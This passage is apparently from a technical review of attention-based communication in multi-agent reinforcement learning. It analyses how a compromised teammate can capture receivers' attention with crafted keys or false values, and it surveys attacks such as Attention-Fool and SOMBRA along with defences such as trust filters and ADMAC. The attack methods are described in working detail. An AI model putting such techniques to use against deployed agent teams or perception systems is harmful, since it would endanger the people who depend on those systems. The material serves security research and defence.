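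A common part in the receivers' queries may be useful to an honest team, because it lets a sender mark a message as important to everybody. Das and colleagues found that cars in the harder traffic junction task received the most attention after crossing one junction and before reaching the next, where their observations matter most for avoiding collisions. This suggests that some keys score well with many receivers. In their coloured-shapes example, however, the two agents seeking red attended early on to a teammate standing on red, while the agent that had already found green attended to itself. By the end, all four attended mainly to themselves, which would be hard to explain if their queries were nearly identical.

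Nobody appears to have measured how closely the queries of a trained agent team cluster. The nearest measurement is in *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026), which examines hidden states in a combat game where five units run the same network and have no message channel. It uses effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors spans. The effective rank was about 1.5 for the five agents and about 8 for 48 agents sharing a policy in another game.

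The five-agent figure is only weak evidence of clustering. The study averaged each agent's hidden state over time, which removes temporary differences. Effective rank also can't distinguish vectors that point the same way from vectors that point in opposite directions along one line, and the attack depends on that difference. The hidden states still carried some individual information, since a simple classifier could use them to tell which of three types a unit was about 74% of the time, and a query layer could magnify such differences. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) note in *Prism* that agents with fully shared networks often end up behaving alike, which is also consistent with clustering but doesn't establish it.

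Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, measured the queries in three language models, Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. Before the models add information about word position, the queries within an attention head (one of many attention units that run side by side) point in nearly the same direction. In Llama3, a single direction accounts for more than 75% of their spread around the origin on average. The keys also form a tight cluster, which points somewhat away from the queries, so typical scores are negative. The first token's key is close to zero, so its score is also near zero and typically higher than the others.

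If an agent team had this geometry, an attacker could capture attention without knowing the queries. In a team of 20 where every honest score is −3, an all-zero key takes 51% of each receiver's attention. If the honest scores are −5.14, it takes 90%.

Even within one language model, only some attention heads work this way. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in some heads the queries align with one token's nearly constant key across very different inputs, while in others they align better with ordinary keys.

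Similar queries can attend to different keys. Salishev and colleagues prove that a query within distance $\rho$ of a point $c$ has the same top-scoring keys as $c$ if those keys' scores at $c$ exceed all others by more than $2\rho K/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $K$ is the length of the longest key and $d_k$ is the key dimension. In a small image model, queries from one cluster mostly attended to the same keys. Queries in the language model Pythia-70M clustered more tightly, but those in one cluster attended to different keys. When no key leads by much, small differences between queries determine the ranking. An attacker that knows the direction the queries share can create a large lead by lengthening its key in that direction.

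### A direct test in image recognition

The most direct study of how one key can attract many queries comes from image recognition. In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues examined vision transformers, which compute attention between patches of an image, and asked whether an adversary who controls one patch can draw nearly all the queries' attention to it.

They began with a controlled test on random data. Each token was a list of $d_k$ random numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The keys were the tokens multiplied by $w$, and the queries were the tokens multiplied by $-w$. The adversary could change each number in one token by at most $\epsilon$, and it succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token's key a weight of 0.99 or more. Lovisotto and colleagues then measured the smallest $\epsilon$ that was enough. Three conditions made the attack easier:

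- larger projection weights, the $w$ that turns tokens into queries and keys;
- more dimensions;
- inputs that are further off-centre, with a mean $\mu$ further from zero.

A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows why. Lowering every number in the adversary's token by $\epsilon$ raises its score with query $j$ by

$$\frac{w^2\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{d_k}} \times (\text{sum of the entries of token } j)$$

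This gain averages $w^2\epsilon\mu\sqrt{d_k}$, with a standard deviation of $w^2\epsilon$ across queries. When the mean is zero, the change raises the adversary's score for half the queries and lowers it for the other half. To raise it for 95% of them, $\mu$ must be at least about 0.41 in 16 dimensions or 0.21 in 64. Larger weights make each gain bigger but don't increase the share of queries for which the score rises.

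Lovisotto and colleagues explain the off-centre condition in terms of clusters. As $\mu$ grows, the queries and keys move apart into two groups without spreading out. From a distant key, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction, so the key can move towards all of them at once. If queries and keys are mixed, a key that moves closer to some queries moves away from others. The test creates the separation by giving the two multipliers opposite signs, so it shows what clustering makes possible but not how often clustering occurs.

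Trained image models seem to meet the conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues multiplied the query and key matrices together and computed the product's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this value was about 0.8 before training. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same design but was trained differently. In the fifth encoder layer of DETR, a model that locates objects in images, it grew from about 1.3 to 50. These models also have many dimensions, and their normalisation layers can leave the inputs off-centre.

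### Why ordinary attacks missed the weakness

A standard attack computes the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then takes a small step in the most harmful direction and repeats. In an attention layer with output $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, the change has two parts:

$$\sum_i (\text{change in } \alpha_i)\, v_i \;+\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, (\text{change in } v_i)$$

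Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part through the values. In the last layers of the ViT models, it was between a quarter and a half as large.

The softmax causes this imbalance. If a message has weight $\alpha$, its weight grows at a rate of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ as its score rises. In a team of 20, a message that scores −5.14 has a weight of 0.03%, and raising its score by 0.1 adds only 0.003 percentage points. Raising it by 10.28 would give the message a weight of 90%. For an attack based only on the effect of small changes, raising the score brings almost no benefit in the first step, so the attack mostly changes the values instead. The model then withstands the attack and looks more robust than it is.

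Their remedy, a set of attack objectives called Attention-Fool, rewards the attack for raising the scores before the softmax. The basic version maximises the targeted key's average score over all $n$ queries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{q_j \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

For a given set of queries, this pushes the key toward the average query, and the push doesn't fade when the attention weight is tiny. A second version targets only the query of the class token, which gathers evidence for the final label. The results below use the class-token version for ViT and DeiT, and the all-queries version, applied to the first encoder layer, for DETR.

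| Model and measure | No attack | Ordinary attack | With attention term | Attention term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384, accuracy | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% | Not reported |
| DeiT-B-384, accuracy | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% | Not reported |
| DETR-R50, average precision | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| DETR-R101, average precision | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |

The ordinary attack on the ViT and DeiT models used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The patch covered 0.17% of the image for these models and less than 0.64% for DETR. Diverting attention was enough to hide nearly every object from DETR-R101, even though the attack did not directly target the detections. The weakness varied greatly between models, and DeiT-B-384 barely got worse. The attention term did not consistently help when the adversary wanted one particular wrong label.

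To find out where the damage came from, Lovisotto and colleagues restored the clean version of the one targeted token, out of at least 625. After the attention attack, this raised DETR-R101's precision from 2.05 to 50.71. After the ordinary attack, it raised precision only from 31.76 to 33.35. Most of the attention attack's harm therefore came from a single token, though the replacement restores the token's value as well as its key.

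### What work in 2025 and 2026 has added

Later attacks on image models confirm the small-gradient problem. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR-R50's attention by making changes across the whole image that were too small to see. Setting the attack's target before the softmax cut average precision from 42.1 to 0.97, while setting the same target after the softmax cut it only to 7.96.

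The target in that test was uniform attention. The researchers also tried reversing the ranking of the keys, shuffling it, and moving the peak to the least relevant key, and each brought precision below 3. A network that relies on attention can therefore fail even when no single key captures most of the attention. This attack altered every token, though, whereas a compromised teammate directly controls only its own message.

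Jayasundara and colleagues also tested deformable attention, in which each query selects a few locations in the image to read from. No single key is available to every query, so an attacker can't draw them all to one token. They describe a 2025 attack that works around this limit with two patches, one of which redirects nearby queries towards the other. Their own attack reduced the score of a detector with deformable attention from 56.8 to 1.44. Letting the receiver select where to read therefore blocks the simplest form of capture, but doesn't make the attention robust to other attacks.

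*PatchGuard* (2025) reports that a vision transformer was less vulnerable when each token spread its attention over more of the other tokens. The attacks were small changes to an image, so the result may not hold for a malicious teammate. A receiver that spreads its attention evenly has no strong match among the honest messages, which makes the capture condition easier to meet.

### From an image patch to a teammate

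An adversary who controls an image patch can influence its key only indirectly. They choose pixels within a fixed range, and the network turns those pixels into a key and a value together, then recomputes both in every layer. A compromised TarMAC agent chooses its key directly, so it doesn't need large key projections or extra dimensions to magnify a small change. It still benefits if the loyal agents' queries are long and point in roughly the same direction.

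The small-gradient problem doesn't hinder this attacker. The score is linear in the key, so moving the key along the query raises the score at the same rate whatever the current attention weight. But small gradients may mislead people who test agent teams. If the receiver uses softmax attention, the gradient-based ranking of Standen and colleagues would put a message with almost no weight near the bottom, even if a rewritten key could give it most of the weight. A test that covers insiders should also search for keys that raise the scores directly.

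The accuracy figures from attacks on image models don't apply to communicating agents. Those attackers knew the exact image and could refine a patch for hundreds of steps, while a compromised agent has to guess its teammates' queries. Image models also apply attention in many layers and heads, but TarMAC has a single attention step per round.

### Several rounds in one time step

TarMAC agents can exchange messages more than once before they act. On the hard traffic junction, a second round raised the success rate from 84.6% to 97.1%, and Das and colleagues found no further gain from more than two. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) explains that repeated rounds spread information and make the agents' understanding of the situation more consistent. False information can also spread through these rounds.

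In an idealised linear model, each loyal agent passes on the weighted average it has just received, while the compromised agent repeats its original content. Every loyal agent gives the compromised agent the same weight $a$ in each round. After one round, a share $a$ of each loyal agent's content comes from the attacker. In the second round, the attacker contributes $a$ directly. The other $1-a$ comes from loyal agents, whose content is already a share $a$ false. The total is

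$$a + (1-a)\,a = 1-(1-a)^2$$

A weight of 0.5 thus becomes a share of 0.75 after two rounds, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.99, and the 5% of uniform averaging in a team of 20 becomes 9.75%. The second round nearly doubles a weak attacker's share but adds little to a strong one's, so it narrows the relative gap between attention and averaging. An attacker with a weight of 0.5 has 10 times the share it would have under averaging after one round, and 7.7 times after two.

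Repeated rounds also let the attacker reach receivers whose queries oppose its key. Suppose that in the first round the attacker gets 90% of the attention from half of the loyal agents and almost none from the rest. If each agent in the second group then gives half its attention to the first group in the next round, 45% of what it receives is the attacker's content. A team with only one round per time step can spread false content in a similar way, but more slowly.

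TarMAC's real update differs from the linear model:

$$h'_j = \tanh\big(W_{h\to h'}\,[\,c_j \,\Vert\, h_j\,]\big)$$

The receiver joins the average $c_j$ to its own hidden state $h_j$, multiplies the result by a trained matrix, and applies tanh, which squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. The output is its new hidden state $h'_j$, which it uses to compute a new query, key and value. This update includes the receiver's own information again in full, and the matrix can shrink, enlarge or reverse the attacker's content. The attention weight also changes between rounds, because the queries and keys are new and the attacker can send a different message. The true effect can therefore be smaller or larger than $1-(1-a)^2$.

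If the size of values is not limited, the attacker could use the first round to make the receivers' second-round queries similar. It sends every receiver a key of zeros, which always gets some weight, and a value large enough to outweigh the receiver's own state. This pushes the numbers in $h'_j$ to −1 or 1, in the same pattern for every receiver. Because the agents share parameters, their second-round queries are then almost identical, and an attacker with a copy of those parameters can calculate them in advance. Even queries that pointed in opposite directions in the first round would give no protection after it. No one appears to have tested this on a trained team, and the attack would fail if receivers clipped incoming values tightly enough that their own states still affected the result.

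## Why a high attention weight is not a sign of trust

When a TarMAC receiver gives one teammate most of the weight, it is natural to assume that the receiver has found that teammate reliable. Researchers often describe attention weights in similar terms. Pina and colleagues, for example, use MARC's weights to define the importance of each teammate's message. If important messages were also trustworthy ones, attention would protect a team, because the others would listen less to a liar. The argument that attention makes a liar more influential runs as follows:

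1. The sender writes its own key.
2. Training rewards receivers for attending to relevant messages.
3. Every sender is honest during training.
4. The weight therefore reflects how relevant the key makes a message look, whether or not the content is true.

### How training ties the weight to relevance

In TarMAC, the key is the only part of a message that affects its attention weight. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this key as a feature vector that represents the characteristics of the message's content. In a loyal team, that description is accurate only because one trained network produces both the key and the value.

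A short derivation shows what training rewards. Let $c$ be the receiver's averaged input, and let $g$ be the gradient of the team's expected reward with respect to $c$, which shows how the reward responds to small changes in that input. If sender $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$ and value $v_i$, a slightly higher score for it changes the reward at the rate

$$\alpha_i\; g \cdot (v_i - c)$$

Training raises a sender's score when its value would help the receiver more than the current average does, and lowers the score when the value would help less.

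In an honest team, content that looks useful is also true. A receiver can earn the full reward by matching keys to queries, so it gains nothing by checking whether messages are true. Early in training, the agents' messages are close to random, which probably trains receivers to ignore noise. But they never encounter a well-formed message from a malicious sender.

A high attention weight is not evidence that an agent is honest. Whether a compromised agent gets more than its uniform share of attention depends on the key it sends.

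### An honest key on a false message

In the coloured-shapes task, an adversary controlling agent 2 could send the agent's usual key for blue while standing on bare floor. It can give the agent's own trained network a made-up observation of a blue shape and broadcast the resulting key, without knowing anyone's query or optimising anything.

The receiver cannot detect this lie from the key alone, because the false message and the true one have the same key, and any function of the key gives them the same weight. This would still be true if designers replaced the dot product with a neural network of any size, or gave that network the receiver's query as well. To tell the messages apart, the receiver needs other evidence, such as the value, its own observations, its teammates' reports or the sender's record.

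The receiver could still learn how often such keys are false. Suppose it has four teammates, three loyal and one lying. Each loyal teammate finds blue in 5% of time steps, and the liar sends the key for blue at every step. Only 13% of the blue keys the receiver gets are then true. It would do well to ignore them, but it would then also ignore a loyal teammate that had found blue. If the liar sends the key in only 5% of steps, 75% of the blue keys are true, and the receiver has good reason to keep listening.

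### A broken sensor

A fault can instead produce a meaningless key, which attention may well ignore. Suppose the key points in a random direction and both the key and the query have length 4. In a team of five where one loyal message scores 3 and the other loyal messages score zero, the faulty agent gets less than the uniform weight of 20% about 96% of the time. Its typical weight is about 4%, so attention reduces its influence to about a fifth of what uniform weighting would give it.

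This protection depends on a loyal teammate having something relevant to send. If all the loyal messages score zero, the random key gets more than 20% of the weight half the time, and nearly half of the weight about one time in ten.

The effect of a fault also depends on where it occurs. Noise added to the key after the network has written it will usually make the key a poor match. But if a faulty camera registers blue everywhere, the network still works and turns the false data into a normal key for blue. This key is the same as the liar's, even though the agent with the faulty camera isn't malicious.

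### What training against liars would need

Designers could include lying agents in training so that the team learns to distrust them. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which a self-interested agent learned to send false messages to a cooperative team. When the cooperative agents continued training alongside it, they learned to counteract the lies. Its messages no longer reduced their performance, and the self-interested agent did significantly worse.

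That team used a graph neural network without TarMAC's keys and queries. TarMAC's formula gives a receiver less room to distrust a message, because the score depends on the receiver's own knowledge only through the query. If keys encoded locations, a receiver that had searched one corner could learn to form queries that score low with keys for that corner. This would protect it from a liar who reports a find there, but not from one who names a corner it hasn't visited.

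Later layers of the receiver's network could discount false content, but they receive the messages already mixed together by the weighted average. The attention score also has no term for the sender's identity. If the team discovered that agent 2 lies, the receivers could lower agent 2's weight only if the key, which agent 2 writes itself, identified it as the sender.

The liars in training must also resemble the one that later attacks. Mitchell and colleagues assume that the team cannot train against its adversary's behaviour.

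In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined how the language model Llama 3.1 8B attends to messages from other agents. In the example they show, the model paid more attention to untrustworthy messages than to a benign one. This is a single example, but anyone who took high attention as a sign of trust would have trusted the wrong messages.

The pattern of attention was still informative. He and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 messages, some benign and the rest with one labelled flaw each, such as a factual error or faulty logic. They trained simple classifiers on the average attention from each of the model's 32 heads. Under four kinds of attack, the resulting system flagged 77% to 90% of the malicious messages. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in attack-free runs that the team solved correctly. When the system was unsure about a factual statement, it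 consulted another model with access to Google Search, so attention alone did not always determine whether a message was true.

Murimi (2026) warns in *BARD-MARL* that a trained policy may route information through faulty or adversarial agents, and built a detector to find them among agents that control traffic lights. The detector combines each agent's behaviour with the probabilities that the communication system has learned for its links. On a grid of 100 agents, it gave a randomly chosen bad agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one 98% of the time under two kinds of attack. On a grid of 25 agents under a coordinated attack, scores based on behaviour alone did so 92% of the time. An insider that lies in its messages but otherwise acts normally would probably be harder to find.

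### Do the weights even track relevance?

*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives reason to doubt the assumption, made so far in this argument, that trained receivers give relevant messages high weights. The paper compares TarMAC with its own communication method, NDQ, in combat tasks from the video game StarCraft II. For the comparison, the researchers added TarMAC's attention to QMIX, a method for training teams that otherwise don't communicate. They also reduced the units' sight range from 9 to 2 so that the units depended more on each other's information.

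After training, the researchers deleted the 80% of messages with the smallest attention weights. The attention-based team's performance dropped significantly, though it should have stayed about the same if those messages were irrelevant. On one map, an Overseer (a flying scout) sees four enemy Reapers that two Roaches have to find and kill. With the messages deleted, the attention-based team did no better there than QMIX without communication. NDQ's performance dropped only a little when the researchers removed 80% of its messages.

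The Overseer map is a harsh test, though. Its three agents have six links between them, and the team needs a third of these, the two from the Overseer to each Roach. If the experimenters kept only the top 20% of links at every step, they would have cut a needed message even with perfect weights. On another map, an Overseer has to guide ten Banelings. The ten links it needs are only 9% of the 110 on that map, so with perfect weights the experimenters would have kept them all.

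A softmax weight also compares a message only with the others that the same receiver gets. A Roach that needs two reports may give each 50%, while a unit that needs no information must still distribute 100% among its messages. If an experimenter ranks the weights of all receivers together and cuts the lowest, the cut can remove needed messages and leave useless ones. NDQ's training, by contrast, penalised unnecessary communication, which prepared it for the test. The result is therefore good evidence that a low-weight message can matter, but weaker evidence that receivers rank their own messages badly.

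*Emergent Communication with Attention* (2023) notes a continuing debate about how far attention weights in general explain a model's predictions. This uncertainty does not make capture harder, because a key that matches the query gets a high score whether or not the weights track relevance.

### Agents the team already listens to

An adversary may not need a crafted key if it takes over an agent the others already rely on. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, studied T2MAC, a system in which agents learn whom to communicate with. They report that 30% of the channels between pairs of agents carried nearly 70% of the communication. An adversary that controls an agent on a busy channel can leave its keys unchanged and falsify only the values.

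These figures count how often agents communicated, not the attention weight they gave each message. An agent might hear from a teammate at every step and still give its messages little weight. Communication may also be less concentrated than the 70% figure suggests. In StarCraft, Ma and colleagues give a frequency of 47.3 for the busiest channel and 28.6 for the average one, so 30% of the channels could have carried at most 50% of the communication. The same calculation gives a limit of 55% for their predator-prey task, so the 70% presumably comes from a different task.

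T2MAC's win rate in StarCraft fell from 81.2% under normal conditions to 27.8% against an attacker that had learned which false messages did the most damage. Ma and colleagues then trained an adversary to close the channels whose loss hurt the team most, while closing as few as possible, and retrained the team against it. They call this method DMAC.

| T2MAC in StarCraft | Before DMAC | After DMAC |
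|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the busiest channel | 47.3 | 42.5 |
| Frequency of the least busy channel | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| Win rate without attack | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| Win rate under the learned attack | 27.8% | 60.4% |

The team became more robust as its communication became more even, which suggests that concentration was part of the problem. But the retraining also gave the agents practice in coping without important messages, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Standen and colleagues found that altering the most influential messages did at least as much harm as altering random ones in almost all their scenarios.

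### Checking teammates' reports against each other

A receiver can instead base its weights on evidence the sender doesn't control. Agents close to each other see related parts of the world, so their reports should agree, and the filter by Mitchell and colleagues relies on this.

Each agent encodes its observation as a list of estimates with a margin of uncertainty for each, and broadcasts the list. The receiver also knows where every sender is relative to itself. It combines the reports and positions in a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how strongly values at nearby points go together. For each neighbour, it considers three possibilities:

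- The neighbour is telling the truth, and its report fits those of the agents around it.
- It is telling a plausible lie, which describes a scene that could exist but has no connection to what its neighbours see.
- It is telling an implausible lie, which doesn't resemble a normal observation at all.

The receiver works out how well each combination of these possibilities explains all the reports. Its confidence in a neighbour is the total probability of the combinations in which that neighbour is truthful. Suppose the receiver is initially 90% sure that a neighbour is truthful, but the report is 100 times more likely if the neighbour is lying. Bayes' theorem then lowers the confidence to about 8%.

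The confidence $c_i(j)$ of receiver $i$ in sender $j$ multiplies the sender's message in the sum

$$f_i = \sigma\Big(h_0(z_i) + \sum_{j} \frac{c_i(j)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal N_i||\mathcal N_j|}}\; h_1(z_j)\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is a sample from sender $j$'s report, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are trained linear transformations, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $|\mathcal N_i|$ is the number of agents within range of agent $i$, including itself. If six agents can all hear each other, the square root equals 6, so a message's weight is its confidence divided by 6. The amplification factor is then equal to the confidence, which can't exceed 1. A compromised sender can keep its uniform weight or lose some of it, but it has no way to gain more.

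Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter on six agents that had to decide together whether an image showed an aeroplane or a car. Each agent saw a 9 × 9 patch of the 32 × 32 image. They replaced one agent with an adversary and measured how much the loyal agents' loss, a measure of how wrong their answers were, rose. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Adversary | Rise in loss, no filter | Share of the rise removed by the filter | Rise that remains |
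|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4.7% | 33% | about 3% |
| Naive | 578% | 99.7% | about 2% |
| Cautious | 61.8% | 97.5% | about 2% |
| Omniscient | 34.2% | 15% | about 29% |

The naive adversary reduced the team's accuracy from 75.0% to 50.2%, no better than guessing between two answers. The filter restored accuracy to 75.2%. It also gave the faulty agent very little weight, but that agent had done little harm even without the filter.

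The 15% figure for the omniscient adversary understates how much the filter protects the team. This adversary had trained its messages to get past the filter, which forced it to tell milder lies, so its messages did far less damage than the naive agent's even without the filter. An adversary that knows the filter raises the loss by 29%, compared with 578% for the naive agent in an undefended team.

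A simpler filter, which judged whether each message was plausible by itself, gave the faulty agent an average confidence of 0.948, close to full trust. An adversary that had learned to defeat this filter raised the loss by 0.312 from a normal level of 0.508. Comparing the reports with each other cut that rise to 0.008. This fits the copied-key case, where the message looks normal and only outside evidence can show that it is false.

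In a second test, six agents had to explore a grid, and one of them sent misleading messages to gain more area for itself. Against a naive liar, the team's early coverage was 64% of what a fully cooperative team achieved, and the filter raised this to 92%. Against an omniscient liar, coverage with the filter was 80%. Mitchell and colleagues also tried taking the median of the messages instead of their sum, but this reduced coverage to 71% even when every agent was honest, because the median discarded most of the honest messages.

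The filter works only where observations overlap. If only one agent can see the blue shape, none of its neighbours can confirm the report. Mitchell and colleagues add that no filter can catch every adversary without hindering honest agents, since a capable adversary can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. Other evidence might help. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023), for instance, proposes a check that uses the past behaviour of an agent's neighbours.

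### Checking a message against the receiver's own observation

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents ADMAC, a system in which each receiver judges messages against what it has seen itself, so teammates' reports don't need to overlap. If a message puts the target at (1, 1) and the receiver has already searched there without success, the receiver has reason to doubt the message.

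ADMAC first computes a preference for each possible action from the receiver's hidden state $h_i$. Each message $m_j$, read together with the receiver's observation $o_i$, then adds preferences of its own:

$$v_i = f_{BP}(h_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_i(m_j)\, f_{MP}(o_i, m_j)$$

The functions $f_{BP}$ and $f_{MP}$ are trained networks, and a softmax turns the total $v_i$ into action probabilities. A reliability estimator network computes the weight $w_i(m_j)$, between 0 and 1, from the message and the receiver's hidden state and observation. Each message adds a separate term to $v_i$, so the receiver can reduce one message's influence without changing the other terms.

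To train the estimator, Yu and colleagues first trained a normal team, then replaced some of its messages with random ones and others with messages optimised to mislead. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the receiver would most likely have chosen without interference, so some altered messages earned the label and some honest ones did not.

The experimenters compared ADMAC with three alternatives: TarMAC, a team with adversarial training (which faces attacks while it learns), and AME, which acts on the consensus of randomly chosen subsets of messages. Teams of five played three games, scored by the number of steps they took to finish. The experimenters altered each message with a probability of up to 30%, using four attacks: random noise, the most harmful of ten random messages, a single gradient step, and five smaller gradient steps.

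Random noise did the least damage. Under the stronger attacks, the team with adversarial training finished in fewer steps than TarMAC, but it was slightly slower without an attack. AME gave some protection but performed badly without an attack, because a consensus suppresses information that only one agent has. ADMAC had the best overall results. In one game where agents search for a fixed prey, it was faster than TarMAC even without an attack.

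The poor result for AME may depend on the task. In the StarCraft tests by Ma and colleagues, adding AME to T2MAC raised the normal win rate from 81.2% to 82.2%. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) finds AME unsuitable for small teams where every message is essential.

Yu and colleagues' comparison shows that TarMAC's attention is not an adequate defence. They didn't test a team that averaged its messages, so the comparison can't show whether attention made the attacks worse. Their attacks also altered messages from any sender, whereas a malicious teammate controls every message from one sender.

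Like the sigmoid weights that Vijay and colleagues tried, Mitchell and colleagues' confidences and ADMAC's reliabilities don't have to add up to one, so giving a liar's message a high weight doesn't lower the weights on other teammates' messages. A receiver that distrusts all its teammates' messages can give them low weights and rely on its own observation. In TarMAC, it could do so only by giving nearly all the weight to its own last message.

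How well ADMAC works depends on what the receiver can check. In the game where agents collect food, the estimator caught 90% of the messages it was meant to detect, and 86% of its detections were correct. The figures were 87% and 84% in the search for prey, but 79% and 76% in a treasure hunt where each agent knows the location of one treasure and must direct the others to it. In that game the receiver can't see the treasure for itself, so it has little to compare with the message. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a limitation of ADMAC is the difficulty of judging a message's reliability when only the sender has the information it carries.

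## What experiments show about amplification and dampening

An attacker's weight can rise far above $1/N$ with a crafted key or fall far below it with a meaningless one. Only experiments can show what happens in trained teams, and Yu and colleagues, who attacked TarMAC, did not compare it with a team that averages its messages.

### What a decisive test needs

Experimenters would train two teams with the same task, number of agents, and networks. One team would weight messages by attention, and the other would give every message the weight $1/N$. An adversary would then take over one agent's messages in each team.

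| Team | What the adversary changes | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The value | Harm at a fixed weight |
| Attention | The value, with an honest key | Whether trained weights amplify or dampen an ordinary-looking lie |
| Attention | The key and the value | How much control of the key adds |
| Attention | The key, with an honest value | Harm from crowding out the other messages |

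The experimenters would also record the compromised agent's attention weight at every step, which gives the amplification factor. Without the weight, they couldn't tell a slightly false value with a high weight from a very false value with a low one.

Both teams need the same limit on values, which is hard to set because two networks trained separately can use different scales. A change of 1 may be extreme for one team and ordinary for the other. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), a study of cars that share sensor data, addresses this by making the permitted change proportional to the receiving car's own features.

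Two controls would help. One deletes the compromised agent's messages, because a team may perform worse simply from losing that agent's reports. The other deletes everyone's messages, because a team that hardly uses communication will look robust with any weighting.

If values are bounded, the formulas predict that a larger team dilutes the harm only under averaging. Repeating the test with 5, 20 and 50 agents would show whether this is true.

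### An attacker's weight among 50 cars

The closest experiment to this design comes from cooperative perception, in which cars combine their sensor data to detect other vehicles. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) recorded how much attention a receiving car gave to one compromised car.

Each car turns its laser scans into a feature map, a grid seen from above with a list of $C$ numbers for every location, and broadcasts it. At each location, receiver $v$ gives car $j$ the weight

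$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{X_v \cdot X_j/\sqrt{C}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{X_v \cdot X_l/\sqrt{C}}}$$

where $X_j$ is car $j$'s list for that location. This is TarMAC's formula, except that the same list serves as query, key and value.

The SOMBRA attack makes small changes to the compromised car's feature map, in ten steps, to hide vehicles from the receiver and to raise the attacker's average attention weight. Wang and colleagues could switch off the second goal to see what difference it made.

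This comparison used a simulated traffic jam with 50 cars, where a uniform weight would be 2%. With the attention goal, the attacker got more than 25% of the receiver's attention at a step size of 0.01 and more than 90% at a step size of 0.1. Without that goal, the attacker's weight stayed much closer to 2%. Multiplied by 50, the two higher weights give amplification factors of more than 12 and more than 45.

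This is the best evidence that capture happens in a trained network as well as in the formulas. It also suggests that an attacker doesn't get a high weight by accident, since attacking the content alone left the compromised car with a roughly ordinary share of the weight.

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the attacker's weight:

$$a \le \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}, \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\epsilon_{\max}\,\lVert X_v\rVert_1}{\sqrt{C}}$$

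Here $\Delta$ is the rise in the attacker's score, $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest change to any number in its list, and $\lVert X_v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the receiver's list. If all the scores were equal before the attack, the first expression is the same as the capture condition. An attacker among 50 cars then needs its score to rise by 2.8 to get 25% of the attention and by 6.1 to get 90%. Tiny changes can raise the score this much because, as the second expression shows, each number in the list adds a little to it.

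The higher weight also made the attack more effective. Wang and colleagues tested four detection systems in scenes with two to five cars and counted how often the attack removed every detection. Adding the attention goal raised this success rate in all four systems, especially with more cars. For Where2comm, the rate with five cars rose from below 80% to nearly 100%.

For the traffic jam, they compared SOMBRA with an older attack that ignores attention.

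| Detection system | Vehicles missed, no attack | Older attack | SOMBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 39.9% | 56.9% | 99.3% |
| CoAlign | 11.0% | 59.4% | 100% |
| Where2comm | 24.6% | 28.3% | 71.0% |
| V2VAM | 1.8% | 97.5% | 100% |

The whole difference can't be attributed to attention alone, because the two attacks also use different formulas for hiding vehicles. V2VAM is a special case because, besides using attention, it takes the maximum across cars and adds this to the merged features, so a very large number affects the result whatever its attention weight. The older attack was already enough to stop V2VAM from detecting vehicles.

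In another test, SOMBRA hid one chosen vehicle from an AttFusion receiver in 99.6% of frames, even though the vehicle was within range of the receiver's own sensors. The softmax includes the receiver's own features, so they lose weight along with those of honest teammates. A TarMAC agent should be somewhat better protected, since its own observation also reaches its hidden state by a separate route.

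The experiment still isn't a decisive test. It had no averaging team, and because one list is both key and value, the attacker couldn't change the content without changing the key. The attacker also had an advantage it would lack against TarMAC. Each car broadcasts the list that serves as its query, and SOMBRA uses the list from the previous frame, whereas a TarMAC receiver doesn't broadcast its query.

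### Does a larger team dilute the attack?

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, found that a compromised agent did less damage as the number of honest agents grew. They tested drones that photograph objects from several angles and cars that share laser scans. The compromised agent could change each number in its message by at most 0.1, but random noise of the same size had no effect on detection.

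None of the systems Tu and colleagues tested used attention. The drones averaged their messages, and the cars ran V2VNet, a graph neural network that averages the messages passed between cars as part of its processing. In separate tests, Tu and colleagues also replaced V2VNet's whole fusion step with a plain average and replaced the averages inside it with medians. The table gives average precision, a measure of detection accuracy in which 100 is perfect.

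| How the cars combine messages | 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 82.1 | 89.3 | 92.4 |
| Plain average, attacked | 0.9 | 12.9 | 41.8 |
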